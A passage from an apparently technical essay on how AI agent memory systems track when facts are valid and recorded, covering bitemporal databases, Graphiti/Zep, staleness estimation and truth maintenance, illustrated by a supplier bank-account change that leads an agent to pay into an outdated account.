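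The as-of query shows what the database contained, which may differ from what the agent read or what the company had received. If the notice lay in an employee's inbox from 3 June until somebody entered it on 12 June, the query shows that the agent wasn't at fault for missing it in that period, but doesn't rule out fault by the company. To detect the delay, the company would have to store the date of receipt as well.

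### Putting periods into the algebra

Each fact in a derivation has its own valid time, so the company also needs a rule for the valid time of the conclusion. Dignös, Glavic and colleagues (2019), in *Snapshot Semantics for Temporal Multiset Relations (Extended Version)*, derive one from the semiring that the database already uses. They take any semiring K and replace each annotation with a history, which assigns annotations from K to half-open intervals. The two operations then work as follows:

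- Addition adds the annotations that apply at each moment.
- Multiplication takes every pair of intervals that overlap, one from each history, and attaches the product of their annotations to the overlap.

In symbols, if k and k′ are two histories, their product gives an interval I the annotation

(k · k′)(I) = Σ k(I′) · k′(I″), summed over all I′ and I″ whose overlap is exactly I.

A final step, called coalescing, splits the timeline wherever the annotation changes and merges neighbouring intervals that have the same annotation, so each history has only one written form. Dignös and colleagues prove that these histories form a semiring, the period semiring of K, so the usual query operations apply to them without modification.

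If the annotations are just "yes" and "no", joint support intersects periods and alternative support unites them. Before the notice, the calculation for account 41 is

- pm: [1 January, 1 June)
- qm: [1 March, 1 September)
- pm + qm: [1 January, 1 September)

The match does not affect these dates because it holds throughout. If it held only until 1 July, say because Northgate was about to merge with another company, the combined support would also end on 1 July, even though the letter runs until September. An agent that stores a conclusion should therefore give it the period in which all the supporting facts hold, not the dates of whichever document it read last.

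The single interval from January to September conceals a change in the support. Using provenance polynomials as the annotations brings it out:

| Period | Support for 41, as known before the notice | As known after the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January up to 1 March | pm | pm |
| 1 March up to 1 June | pm + qm | pm + qm |
| 1 June up to 1 September | qm | none |

From 1 June, the notice gives account 88 the support cm. Before the notice arrived, account 41 had only one route in June, so its probability was 0.72. An agent that finds 41 in two documents and ignores their dates would instead use 0.792, the probability calculated earlier for two current records.

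Reading off the annotation for a single day is called a timeslice. Writing τ for the timeslice at day T, R for a table and Q for a query, Dignös and colleagues prove that

τ(Q(R)) = Q(τ(R))

The database can work out the full history of a result and then look up 10 June, or it can run the query on the table as it stood on 10 June. Both methods must give the same result, but many earlier systems broke this rule. In one of the paper's examples, a factory must always have a skilled worker on duty, and a query counts such workers for each hour. The count should be zero from midnight to 3 a.m., but most of the methods compared return no row at all for those hours, so the safety violation never appears. A company that wants to know when it had no valid account for a supplier would have the same problem.

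The method handles only one kind of time at once, so the software must first select the rows on record at the chosen date and then calculate with their valid times, which produces the two columns of the table above. Multiplication also assumes that the facts hold at the same moment. If the company bought goods from Northgate in April and the database gives the purchase a valid time of one day in April, the purchase never overlaps with an account that became valid in June, and the payment would appear to have no basis. The designer has to use a fact that lasts, such as "this invoice is unpaid", or write a query that compares the dates explicitly.

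### Zep and its Graphiti engine

Several agent memory systems now store both when a fact is true and when it was recorded. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, calls the distinction critical, and *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a system that stores when an event happened, when the system took it in and how long each relationship holds. Much of this work uses Zep, a commercial memory service built on the open-source engine Graphiti, as a point of comparison.

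Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, store facts as a graph, in which a fact such as "Northgate uses account 88" is an edge between two entities. Each edge has four timestamps, a start and an end for both valid time and transaction time. When a message comes in, Graphiti does the following:

1. It saves the message unchanged, with the date on which the sender sent it.
2. A language model reads it together with the previous four messages and lists the entities.
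3. The model extracts facts that link those entities and works out their dates.
4. The model compares each new fact with related facts already in the graph. If it finds a contradiction and the periods overlap, Graphiti ends the old fact's valid time where the new fact's begins.

This keeps the old fact but overwrites its end date. On 12 June, Graphiti would change the end date of account 41 from 1 September to 1 June and mark the edge as expired on 12 June. If someone later queries the account for 10 June as known on 10 June, a plain two-date filter finds nothing, because the edge's valid time now ends on 1 June. The same query run on 10 June would have returned 41. The software could ignore end dates set after the query date, but it would need the saved message to recover the original date. The bitemporal table above avoids this problem by keeping both versions of the letter.

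Rasmussen and colleagues tested how well Zep answers questions about past conversations. On 500 conversations of about 60 messages each, a model using Zep scored 94.8%, and the same model given the whole conversation scored 94.4%. They call this test inadequate because the conversations are so short. On the LongMemEval benchmark, which has conversations of about 115,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), GPT-4o scored 71.2% with Zep and 60.2% with the whole conversation, and answered in 2.6 seconds instead of 29. Zep raised its score from 45.1% to 62.4% on questions about time and from 78.2% to 83.3% on questions about updated facts. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, Zep slightly lowered the score on updated facts, from 76.9% to 74.4%.

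None of these tests requires an as-of query with two dates. Zep gives the model each fact's valid time but not its transaction time, so the model can't tell when a fact was recorded. *Beyond Dialogue Time* adds that Zep doesn't use time when it searches for facts, which is consistent with Zep's description of its search as based on wording, meaning and closeness in the graph.

Outside tests have been less favourable. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Graphiti on 385 deliberately difficult cases. Graphiti passed 24% of the cases with a time qualifier, its best category, and 13% of the cases where a differently worded statement replaced an older one. Stores that kept the raw text scored 82% to 100% in most categories. The comparison is partly unfair, because Graphiti returns rewritten facts and the test checks for details of the original wording. But an agent also needs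 those details when it has to copy an account number exactly.

*Ground Truth First* (2026) compares ways to present history to the model. The model answered 79 of 81 questions about former values correctly when its memory kept the current record and described the previous value in the same sentence. It answered 72 correctly when the memory used separate bitemporal edges, apparently because old edges put outdated values back in front of it. This suggests that software should apply the dates itself and give the model only the rows that qualify, with any history in a plain sentence such as "88 since 1 June, previously 41". The gap is only seven questions, though, and the four timestamps may still be useful for storage.

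Step 4 of Graphiti's procedure could also give inconsistent results, because a language model may judge the same two facts differently on another run. Wang calls this replay inconsistency. If a model picks one fact with probability x and the other with probability 1 − x, two independent runs disagree with probability 2x(1 − x), which is 18% when x is 0.9. The remedy is to save the first verdict, with the facts, prompt and model version that produced it, and reuse it later. Wang proves that a log of this kind is necessary in this model of a database, and found that none of the deployed systems in the comparison kept one. The TOKI design also records the combined provenance of the winning and losing facts in an extra row for each decision.

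### A store of versions and a store of keys

*A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti, 2026) describes a store that is closer to the textbook database design. Each memory has a permanent identity and one or more versions, each with four timestamps. An update ends the current version's transaction time and adds a new version. A deletion ends both the transaction time and the valid time. The software never erases a version or changes the valid time of one it has replaced, so a query for Northgate's 10 June account returns 41 using what was recorded by 10 June and 88 using what was recorded by 12 June.

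But their update adds only one row, where the Northgate table needed two. The new version gives account 88 from 1 June, but nothing records that 41 was valid up to that date, so a query for 31 May as known on 12 June would find no account. The search tool they give the agent filters only by valid time. For 10 June it would return both 88 and 41, because the old version's own dates still run until September.

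The store was tested on 60 LongMemEval questions, and a search succeeded if the right answer appeared among the first ten results. Ordinary search, which covers only current versions, succeeded on 46.7% of all questions and 80% of those about updated facts. On the ten questions about time, ordinary search scored 50% and search as of a given date scored 37.5%. The second figure excludes two questions for which the dated search correctly returned nothing. On the remaining eight, ordinary search found five answers and the dated search found three.

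Niksarli and Baheti attribute this to the order in which the software searches and filters. It first fetches the 100 versions most similar to the question from the whole history, then removes those with the wrong dates. Old versions take up places among the 100, and the software ranks the remaining versions by similarity alone. With eight questions, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the mechanism is plausible, and filtering by date before the search would avoid the problem. For a payment, a simpler remedy is to look up the supplier by its identifier instead of searching by similarity.

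MemStrata, a system described in Yadav's *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), takes that approach. It reduces each statement to a subject, a relation and an object, and uses the first two as a key. If a new statement has the same key as a current row but a different object, MemStrata closes the old row, opens a new one and links the old row to it. It doesn't use a language model or a similarity score to judge whether the two statements conflict. Yadav shows that similarity scores would not reliably separate contradictions from restatements. On 98 pairs of statements, contradictions were on average slightly more similar to the original (0.81) than restatements were (0.80), because changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does.

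The main test used four sets of 20 to 30 scenarios about software, such as a timeout that changes from 1,800 to 3,600 seconds. The old and new statements differed only in the value. A small model answered 95% to 100% of questions correctly with MemStrata, compared with 20% to 47% with ordinary retrieval. Much of that gap came from refusals. When Yadav required an answer, accuracy with ordinary retrieval rose to 63% to 85%, but the model gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases, compared with at most 3% with MemStrata.

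The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because ordinary retrieval received both statements without dates or any other sign of their order. The result shows that a store needs to track time in some way, but not that this mechanism is better than putting a date on each passage. In an earlier version of the test, labeling old statements "outdated" raised one baseline's accuracy by 14 points. MemStrata also depends on finding the key. It closed the right row about 97% of the time on the test's tidy sentences, but extraction fell to about 44% on messier text.

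Yadav calls the store bitemporal, but the tested version uses order of arrival instead of dates, and Yadav did not evaluate as-of queries. For Northgate, the store would show account 41 ending and 88 beginning on 12 June, so a query for 10 June would return 41 even after the notice. Order of arrival can also restore an old value. If somebody scans the bank's February letter on 15 June, the store would treat 41 as the newest account and close the row for 88. Graphiti also gives priority to whatever arrived last.

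Each key must also stand for something that has only one value at a time. *Ground Truth First* describes a memory that stored a permanent allergy under "health state" and then overwrote it with a passing cold. Recording a supplier's second bank account could overwrite the first in the same way.

### Missing, wrong and conditional dates

The notice gives no end date for account 88. Northgate may use it for years, or may already have closed it without telling anyone. Cheng and colleagues, whose design for personal agents is still largely unbuilt, leave the end open rather than invent a date, and read it as "still true as far as the system knows". SQL:2011 makes this awkward because, as Illuminated Computing's *Survey of SQL:2011 Temporal Features* (2019) notes, neither column of a period may be empty. Designers often enter 31 December 9999 instead, and an agent could take that to mean the fact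 is guaranteed until then. How long an agent should rely on an open-ended fact depends on how quickly facts of that kind change.

Neither convention fits a fact that ended on an unknown date. If Northgate writes "we no longer use account 41" without saying when it stopped, it stopped between the last confirmation and the date of that message. The row needs an earliest and a latest possible end date, and a query for a day between the two should return "unknown".

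A correction can also be wrong. Suppose the bank writes on 20 June that Northgate changed accounts on 5 June, not 1 June. The company ends the transaction time of the corrected letter and the notice, and adds new versions of both with the new date. A payment to account 41 on 3 June then looks right in the records as of 10 June, wrong as of 12 June and right again as of 20 June. The store can still reproduce each answer, so an employee who spent the week of 12 June trying to recover that payment can show that it looked wrong at the time.

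A typing error should be handled differently from a change of account. If a clerk entered 41 where the letter gave 14, 41 was never valid. The company should end the transaction time of the row containing 41 and store 14 for the whole period from 1 March. If the system only shortened the valid time of 41, the records would still show it as correct for part of that period.

Valid times that come from conversation are often guesses. Under the instructions that Rasmussen and colleagues publish for Graphiti's language model, a fact in the present tense starts on the date of the message, and a fact dated only by year starts at midnight on 1 January of that year. If the text gives no time for the start or end of a relationship, the field stays empty. These inferred start dates look exact but may be badly wrong. If a message of 12 June read "Northgate's account is 88", Graphiti would date the account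 from 12 June, and the payment of 10 June would look correct even in hindsight. If the message read "Northgate changed banks in 2026", Graphiti would date the change from 1 January, which would cast doubt on five months of valid payments. Niksarli and Baheti used a similar shortcut in their test, taking the date of each conversation as the start of every fact in it.

Cheng and colleagues record the time of an event only as precisely as the source allows, so a date given only as a year becomes a year-long interval. This avoids false precision, but the software must distinguish "at some point during 2026" from "throughout 2026", since both have the same endpoints. A flag showing whether a date came from the source or was inferred by the model would let a payment agent refuse to rely on inferred dates.

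Some facts are true only under a condition. Suppose the notice had asked the company to use account 88 from 1 June or from when Northgate's new bank confirmed the account, whichever came later, and the bank confirmed it on 9 June. We can treat the confirmation as a separate fact, e, valid from 9 June. The support for account 88 is then cem, and intersecting the periods gives a start of 9 June. Account 41 remains right until then, so its support is qmē, where ē is the absence of a confirmation and holds up to 9 June.

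Dates cannot express a condition that depends on the payment itself, such as its currency. If Northgate takes euros in account 88 and dollars in account 41, both accounts are valid on the same day, but they will conflict in any store that uses "Northgate, account" as its key. The designer has to include the currency in the key. Otherwise the software will close the row for 41 when the notice about account 88 arrives, and the next dollar payment will go to the euro account.

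## When a fact becomes stale

The notice gave no end date, so an agent that pays Northgate in October can't tell from the recorded dates whether account 88 is still right and will have to judge for itself.

### Staleness, age, falsehood and weak support

A stale fact was once true, or properly accepted, but no longer holds when it is used. A record can be good one day and stale the next without anyone changing it. Staleness does not depend on what the agent knows. Account 41 was stale on 10 June, although no record showed this until 12 June.

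Age is a poor guide to staleness. A birth certificate from 1962 is still as good a source for a birthplace as it was then, because a birthplace can't change. (Its name can, so a certificate may say Leningrad where a form now expects St Petersburg.) But a price-comparison page updated this morning may show a stale price copied from a supplier's list last year, because whoever updated the page did not check the price with the supplier.

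Sorting by date is still useful when the dates are right. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) collected 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and stored the old and new statements together. On 468 test questions about current values, a search by similarity of meaning ranked an outdated statement first 53% of the time and a statement about the wrong fact first less than 1% of the time. Choosing the more recent of the top two results cut the outdated answers to 5%. The dates in this test came from Wikidata, a public database, and marked when each value applied. As Murshed points out, this remedy depends on trustworthy timestamps. It would fail on the price-comparison page, where the stale price has the newest date.

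A tax rate that changes on a known date is a harder case. Suppose a sales tax will rise from 8% to 9% on 1 July. On 30 June, "the rate is 8%" is true, well supported and perhaps only an hour old, but an agent that uses it to prepare an invoice for 2 July will get the amount wrong. The information needed to prevent this error is already available on 30 June. The agent needs to know when each rate applies (its valid time) and compare that with the invoice date, not the date of its search.

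A fact that was wrong from the start, such as a clerk's typing error, isn't stale, so frequent checks for changes won't catch it. Weak support is also different from staleness. The founding date of Veramoor, an invented town, is poorly supported because it came from a guess on a forum, but it can't go stale. An agent needs a better source for a weakly supported fact, but may only need to check the same source again for a stale one.

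### Grading evidence and freshness separately

If an agent stores only a single confidence score for a fact, a score of 0.6 could mean an unreliable source, or a reliable one that nobody has consulted for a year. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) describes a memory for coding agents that grades evidence and freshness separately. Evidence is proven, partial or unknown, and freshness is fresh or stale. If any fact behind an answer is stale, the software withholds the answer, however strong the original evidence, and lists what the agent must check again.

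To detect staleness, the software stores a hash of whatever the agent relied on. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different code. The process has four steps:

1. When the agent verifies a claim, the software finds the exact values and logic that the claim depends on, following any alternative names back to the original definition.
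2. It stores a hash of each of those passages.
3. When a new version of the source arrives, it computes the hashes again. If one differs, the claim becomes stale.
4. If the passage has changed but its new content is missing, the claim becomes "unprovable".

The last outcome would suit a message from Northgate that read "our account has changed, details to follow". The agent would know that account 41 was out of date but have no replacement. Hsu and colleagues also separate a claim's status from what happens to the material it describes, so the company could keep its record of account 41 while refusing to pay into it.

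Hashing the exact passage instead of the whole file avoids many false alarms. In tests on seven small generated codebases, Hsu and colleagues gave agents records of 96 program functions that had been correct under an earlier version of a reference. The new version had about 18 changed values, one change of logic and three definitions deliberately left out. The changes affected about 17 functions, but checking whole files would have flagged about 88.

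The agents had to classify functions as unaffected, affected or unprovable. An agent scored 1 only if it flagged every claim that had lost its support and no others. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median score of 1.00 with the hashed records, 0.27 with prose notes and 0.29 with no notes. The larger Claude Sonnet 5 had a median of 1.00 with the hashed records, 0.97 with prose notes and 1.00 with no notes, because it could usually work out the changes without help.

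The prose notes recorded that someone had checked a function and where, but not the values, so better notes might have narrowed the gap for Haiku. The test also measured the software more than the models' judgement, because in 13 of 14 sessions with hashed records, the agent reported the list that the software gave it. In the other session, Haiku convinced itself that most of a correct list was wrong and reported only 22% of the affected claims. The test did not cover partial or unknown evidence, so the separate evidence grades remain a design proposal.

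A hash check detects changes to a source, not changes in the world. The bank letter is a scanned document, so its hash would be the same on 10 June as on 2 March, even though Northgate had changed accounts. An old wiki page like the one in the Amazon incident would also pass the check, because nobody had edited it. A change of wording, however, would make a fact look stale when it was still true. If the software failed to record a passage that a claim depends on, a change to that passage would produce no warning.

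### Expiry times, rates of change and signals

Software can judge whether a fact is stale by using a fixed expiry time, an estimated rate of change, or a signal that the source has changed. All three methods have long been used on the web, where browsers and search engines keep copies of pages that other people control.

A web cache, which stores pages for reuse, relies mainly on expiry times. The RFC Editor's *HTTP Caching* (2022), the technical standard for such caches, defines a copy as fresh while its age is less than its "freshness lifetime". The original server can set the lifetime or require a check before every use. If it sets no lifetime, the cache may choose one, typically 10% of the time since the page last changed, so a page unchanged for 100 days could be reused for 10. Once the lifetime ends, the cache sends the server the copy's version tag or modification date, and the server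 confirms that the copy is current or sends a new version.

The HTTP caching standard counts a page's age from when the original server produced or last confirmed it, including any time the copy spent in other caches. Agents could adopt the same rule. If an agent copies "Northgate: account 41" on 8 June from a note it wrote in May, the copy should keep the date of the last check with the bank or Northgate, because reading the note doesn't confirm that the account number is still correct.

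"Fresh" here means only that the cache may reuse the copy. An expiry time is easy to enforce, but it is only as accurate as the forecast it is based on. The bank letter's expiry date, for example, was three months too late.

An estimated rate of change instead gives a probability. Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, studied how often a search engine should download pages again. They assumed that each page changes at random at a constant average rate λ, whatever has happened before. The chance that a copy is still current t days after a check is then e^(−λt). If the software checks at regular intervals of length I, the average over an interval is

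(1/I) ∫₀ᴵ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

If a page changes every 10 days on average and the software checks it every 10 days, λI, the average number of changes between checks, is 1. The copy is then current about 63% of the time, because the page can change at any time between checks, sometimes more than once. To keep the copy current 80% of the time, λI must be at most 0.46, so the software must check about twice as often as the page changes.

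These averages weight all moments equally, but an agent acts at particular moments. If the company refreshes its supplier register every Monday and pays invoices every Friday, its payments always rely on copies that are older than average. When λI = 1, the chance that a copy is current falls to 0.37 just before the next check.

The facts that change most often should not always be checked most often. In an example from Cho and Garcia-Molina, one item changes nine times a day, another changes once a day, and the software can make only one check a day. Checking the slower item at midday keeps it current for an extra quarter of a day on average, while checking the faster one adds only 1/36 of a day because it soon changes again. With five items that change one to five times a day and five checks to distribute, the plan that maximises the collection's average freshness never checks the fastest-changing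 item. A company would instead give priority to the facts its agent is about to use and to those where an error would be expensive.

The agent would also have to estimate λ. Using only the history of a supplier that has never changed its account would give an estimate of zero, which would let the agent rely on the account forever, so it is better to pool suppliers. Suppose 40 of the company's 500 suppliers changed accounts last year, a rate of about 0.08 a year. The company recorded the bank letter 98 days before the agent's decision, so there was about a 2% chance that the account had changed. If the company paid all 500 suppliers using information of that age, about ten payments would go to old accounts, even though the risk may seem acceptable for a single payment.

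Software that receives change signals can wait for one before rechecking a fact. The signal may be a changed hash, a message from a server or a letter from a supplier. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) argues that assuming such signals are reliable is too strong, and extends the theory to unreliable ones. Even an imperfect signal helps, because its absence is evidence that nothing has changed. If a fraction s of changes produces a prompt signal, the remaining changes occur at the rate (1 − s)λ. After t days without a signal, the chance that the fact still holds is e^(−(1−s)λt). For a fact that lasts 30 days on average, that chance after five days is 0.98 if signals catch 90% of changes, compared with 0.85 if there are no signals. The calculation depends on knowing s, which a company may overestimate if it never learns of the changes its signals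 missed.

### The gap between decision and action

All three methods can establish that a fact is current when the agent decides, but the payment happens later. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, describe a decision by six timestamps. For Northgate, suppose the company checked the letter's signature when recording it and could cancel the payment until the end of 9 June:

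| Timestamp | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence written | 26 February | The bank wrote the letter |
| Evidence last verified | 2 March | The company checked and recorded the letter |
| Decision | 8 June | The agent chose account 41 |
| Revision deadline | 9 June | The company could still cancel |
| Action | 10 June | The payment went through |
| Outcome observed | 12 June | The notice showed that the account was wrong |

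The freshness gap is the time from the last verification to the decision, here 98 days. The execution gap is the time from the decision to the action, here two days. Together they make up the age of the evidence when the agent acts. At a constant rate of change λ, the probability that the fact still holds at that point is

e^(−λ × freshness gap) × e^(−λ × execution gap)

The first factor can't exceed 1, so the probability can't exceed e^(−λ × execution gap). Merimi and colleagues call this limit the freshness ceiling. An agent reaches it by verifying the fact at the moment of decision, and no further research before the decision can raise it.

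Prices show the effect more clearly than bank accounts because they change more often. Suppose a part's price lasts 30 days on average. The agent verifies it on 5 June, decides on 8 June and orders on 10 June. The probability that the price is still right is then e^(−5/30) ≈ 0.85. If the agent had verified it on 8 June, the probability would have been e^(−2/30) ≈ 0.94. If the order depended on three such facts that change independently, all verified on 8 June, the probability that all three were still right would be at most e^(−6/30) ≈ 0.82.

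Most of the risk with the Northgate account came from the freshness gap. The account changed on 1 June, a week before the decision, so a call to Northgate on 8 June could have revealed the change. If the account had instead changed without warning on 9 June, the same call would have confirmed account 41, and only news received after the call could have prevented the mistake.

### Getting later news to the right decision

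Later news may affect the option an agent chose without mentioning it. In an example from Merimi and colleagues, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the electricity company announces emergency works at a substation from 19:50. The notice doesn't name the restaurant or its district, but the substation supplies that district, so the restaurant will have no power.

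The proposed remedy is a decision ledger, a stored list of decisions that the agent can still revise. Each entry holds the choice, the alternatives, the relevant times, the evidence, and background facts such as which substation supplies the district. When the agent decides, a language model writes a few watch conditions, which describe events that would make the choice wrong. For Northgate, these might include "Northgate announces new bank details" and "Northgate merges with another company". A search program compares each new notice with the ledger and attaches it to the decisions that match best. Just before the revision deadline, the model reads the attached notices and keeps or changes its choice.

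Merimi and colleagues express the accuracy A of the final decisions as

A = (1 − π)K + π[ρS + (1 − ρ)L]

- π is the share of decisions that should change.
- K is the probability that the model keeps a decision that should stand.
- ρ is the probability that decisive news reaches a decision that should change.
- S is the probability that the model changes such a decision when the news arrives.
- L is the probability that it changes such a decision without the news.

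The test used three synthetic streams of decisions and news about invented places, with 110, 75 and 128 decisions on subjects such as restaurants, train journeys and hikes. The models tested across the streams were Qwen3-8B, Ministral 8B, Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The evidence was always correct when the model decided. Without later news, accuracy was 45.5%, 36% and 50% on the three streams. A decision that received no news kept its original choice without consulting the model, so accuracy had to equal the share of decisions that should stand. The figures show how many decisions can become wrong later even when the evidence was correct at the time, but they don't measure how often this happens to real decisions.

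The stream of 128 decisions included notices that reached the choice only through another name or something like a substation. It also had 96 misleading notices about things that the background facts mentioned but that did not matter to the decision, such as the power supply of a tram line the user did not need. The results for keyword search were:

| What the search compared with each notice | Decisive notices delivered | Misleading notices delivered | Accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Accuracy, Qwen3-235B | Accuracy, Ministral 8B |
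|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request and evidence | 62.5% | 17 | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| The same, plus all background facts | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| The same request and evidence, plus watch conditions | 92.2% | 20 | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| Nothing (every notice delivered) | 100% | 96 | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

Watch conditions caught most of the decisive news and let through few misleading notices. Whether it is worth missing some news to avoid misleading notices depends on the model. Claude did about equally well with watch conditions and with all the background, while Ministral did clearly better with watch conditions. Claude wrote the conditions for all three models. On the stream of 75 decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol got every decision right after reading all the notices, about 128 per decision. A strong model may therefore not need the notices filtered when there are this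 few, though reading them all took four times as much text as keyword search. A company with thousands of open decisions and a constant flow of news would have more reason to filter.

Once a decisive notice arrived, the models changed their choice in 91% to 100% of cases on the 128-decision stream. Many of their remaining errors concerned dates. When given only the related news, Ministral and Qwen3-235B abandoned every decision where the disruption would end before the planned activity. Claude made no such mistake. On the 75-decision stream, a simple rule that removed disruptions starting after the activity raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 85.3% to 92.0%. Comparing two dates is a task for ordinary software, even though this gain was only five decisions and could be due to chance.

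The ledger treats delivered news as true, which is dangerous for payments. Criminals often send companies false notices of new bank details, and such a message would match the Northgate watch condition. A match should therefore suspend the payment until someone confirms the change with Northgate, and should never redirect the money by itself.

### Scheduled changes and bursts

The average-freshness formula and the freshness ceiling both assume a constant rate of change. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested this assumption by downloading about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every 10 days on average, the times between changes closely followed the pattern the assumption predicts. Cho and Garcia-Molina acknowledged that daily downloads missed some changes and that pages updated on a regular schedule might not fit the pattern.

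Li, Cline and Loguinov (2015) raised a more serious objection in *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication*. The test combined many pages, and a mixture can look random even when the individual pages don't. They examined the exact times of 44,296 edits made over ten years to one page, the Wikipedia article on George W. Bush, and found that the edits came in bursts and followed a daily cycle. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* (2001) cites similar evidence that people modify most web pages during US working hours, Monday to Friday.

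For the Bush article, Li and colleagues calculated that eight downloads a day would keep a copy current 80% of the time, while a model that assumes a constant edit rate would call for 95. Applying Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula to the article's average of one edit every 1.86 hours gives about 28, so the constant-rate model's error may be smaller than they report, but it is still large. The model overestimates the downloads needed because several edits in a burst make a copy stale only once, and long quiet periods follow.

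However, a low average rate of change can hide a short period when a fact changes often. Suppose a delivery date changes ten times in 300 days, with all ten changes during a ten-day strike. The average is one change every 30 days, so the freshness ceiling for a two-day execution gap is 0.94. Outside the strike, the date is almost certain to hold for two days. During the strike, at about one change a day, the probability that it holds is e^(−2) ≈ 0.14. Merimi and colleagues acknowledge that facts change in bursts. Their argument still holds if the rate varies over time in a known way, because λ × gap can be replaced by the integral of the rate over the gap, but the agent then has to know that there is a strike.

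Regular changes have the opposite effect. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given average rate, evenly spaced changes are the worst case for software that checks without knowing the schedule. If a price changes exactly every 30 days, the chance that a checked price survives the next 30 days is zero, not the 37% that a constant rate predicts. An agent that doesn't know the schedule and checks every 30 days could even have a stale copy almost all the time, if each check came just before a change.

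Regular changes are the easiest to handle once the agent knows the schedule. If the price always changes on the first of the month, a price verified on 2 June is safe for an order on 10 June, but one verified on 30 June is out of date for an order on 1 July. The tax rate also changes on a known date, and the freshness ceiling doesn't apply to it because an agent can know for certain on 30 June what the rate will be on 2 July. Software should therefore use known change dates first, and estimate how often a fact changes only when nobody has announced the changes.

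The web caches' 10% rule is useful for unannounced changes that come in bursts, because it lets a cache reuse a copy for longer the longer the page has gone unchanged. In the Bush article, a long period without edits was a reason to expect a longer one, which would not be true if edits came at a constant rate. After a day without edits, the rule would let a cache reuse its copy for 2.4 hours. The chance of no edit in that time is about 88% under the curve that Li and colleagues fitted to the edits, compared with 28% at a constant rate. Nobody has shown that bank details behave like Wikipedia edits. If they do, the company should check a supplier's account most often just after a change, when a correction or second change is most likely, and less often the longer the account stays the same.

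## What else must be withdrawn when a fact changes

When the company recorded Northgate's notice on 12 June, it had to correct more than the account number. The agent had relied on account 41 to conclude that it could pay the invoice, and on the payment to conclude that the invoice was settled. It might also have scheduled a July payment to the same account. Changing the number in the supplier register doesn't correct those conclusions or any scheduled payment. The company has to find everything that depended on the old account, but keep any conclusions that have other support.

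### Justifications and labels

AI researchers faced this problem in the 1970s, in programs that reasoned from assumptions and had to drop the ones that led to contradictions. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system splits such a program into a problem solver, which draws conclusions, and a separate component, which stores the reasons for them and works out which statements the program should currently treat as true.

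Each stored reason is a justification. In its simplest form, it lists the facts that the program must believe and the facts that it must not believe for the conclusion to follow. The conclusion "pay into account 41" would have two:

| Justification | Must believe | Must not believe |
|---|---|---|
| By the register | p, m | Northgate has sent notice of a change |
| By the bank letter | q, m | Northgate has sent notice of a change |

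Doyle's system relies on one valid justification at a time. If the system is using the register and the company withdraws p, it switches to the bank letter and keeps the conclusion. If the company then withdraws m, neither justification is valid, so the system drops the conclusion and repeats the check for everything that cited it. A notice from Northgate has the same effect. The system also rejects circular support, so an agent's note about account 41 can't be the only reason for believing that note.

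De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, objected that this design can consider only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. The alternative is to label each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that would support it. De Kleer calls such a set an environment, and the system keeps every label

- sound: the conclusion follows from each environment in the label;
- consistent: no environment in the label leads to a contradiction;
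- complete: any consistent environment that supports the conclusion contains one that is in the label;
- minimal: no environment in the label contains another.

To compute a label, the system takes one environment from each fact that a justification cites and merges them, in every possible combination. It then deletes any result that contains a known contradiction or a smaller environment. For Northgate, "a record gives account 41" has the label {p}, {q}, and the match has {m}. Merging them gives {p, m} and {q, m}, the same minimal witnesses that a database query would produce. If u is the assumption that the invoice is unpaid, the labels change as follows:

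| Conclusion | At first | After withdrawing p | After also withdrawing m |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record gives account 41 for Northgate | {p}, {q} | {q} | {q} |
| This invoice's supplier uses account 41 | {p, m}, {q, m} | {q, m} | none |
| The agent should pay this invoice into account 41 | {p, m, u}, {q, m, u} | {q, m, u} | none |

The effect is the same as setting a token to zero.

A contradictory set of assumptions is called a nogood. It can contain several assumptions, so the system can record a conflict without deciding which fact is wrong. Suppose the notice c has arrived but nobody has yet corrected the letter's end date. If the company allows only one account per supplier, {q, c, m} is a nogood for June. Account 41 keeps the label {q, m} and account 88 has {c, m}. Only conclusions that need both the letter and the notice disappear, so the agent can go on checking Northgate's deliveries.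 The payment has to wait until someone finds out which account is right, because the labels don't show that.

Reversing a withdrawal is harder. To remove a nogood, the system must restore every more specific nogood that this one replaced, and it may have to recheck every label. If the notice turns out to be forged, it is simpler to re-enter the bank letter as a new assumption. Current memory systems also often get reversals wrong. In *EvalMem* (2026), a comparison of seven such systems, the hardest questions in the test of changing facts were about changes that were later rolled back, with 47.3% answered correctly.

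Both designs require the problem solver to report every inference and every contradiction. They treat facts as bare symbols, so neither would link "our bank has closed" to account 41. A language model might make that link, but it doesn't normally record which facts each of its conclusions depends on.

### Conflicts that nobody states

A later message can undermine account 41 in several ways:

- An explicit contradiction says that the old fact no longer holds: "We have stopped using account 41."
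- An implicit conflict about the same attribute gives a new value without mentioning the old one, as when Northgate's next invoice has account 88 in its footer.
- A propagated conflict reports a change in something else that the old fact depended on: "Our bank closed all its business accounts in May."

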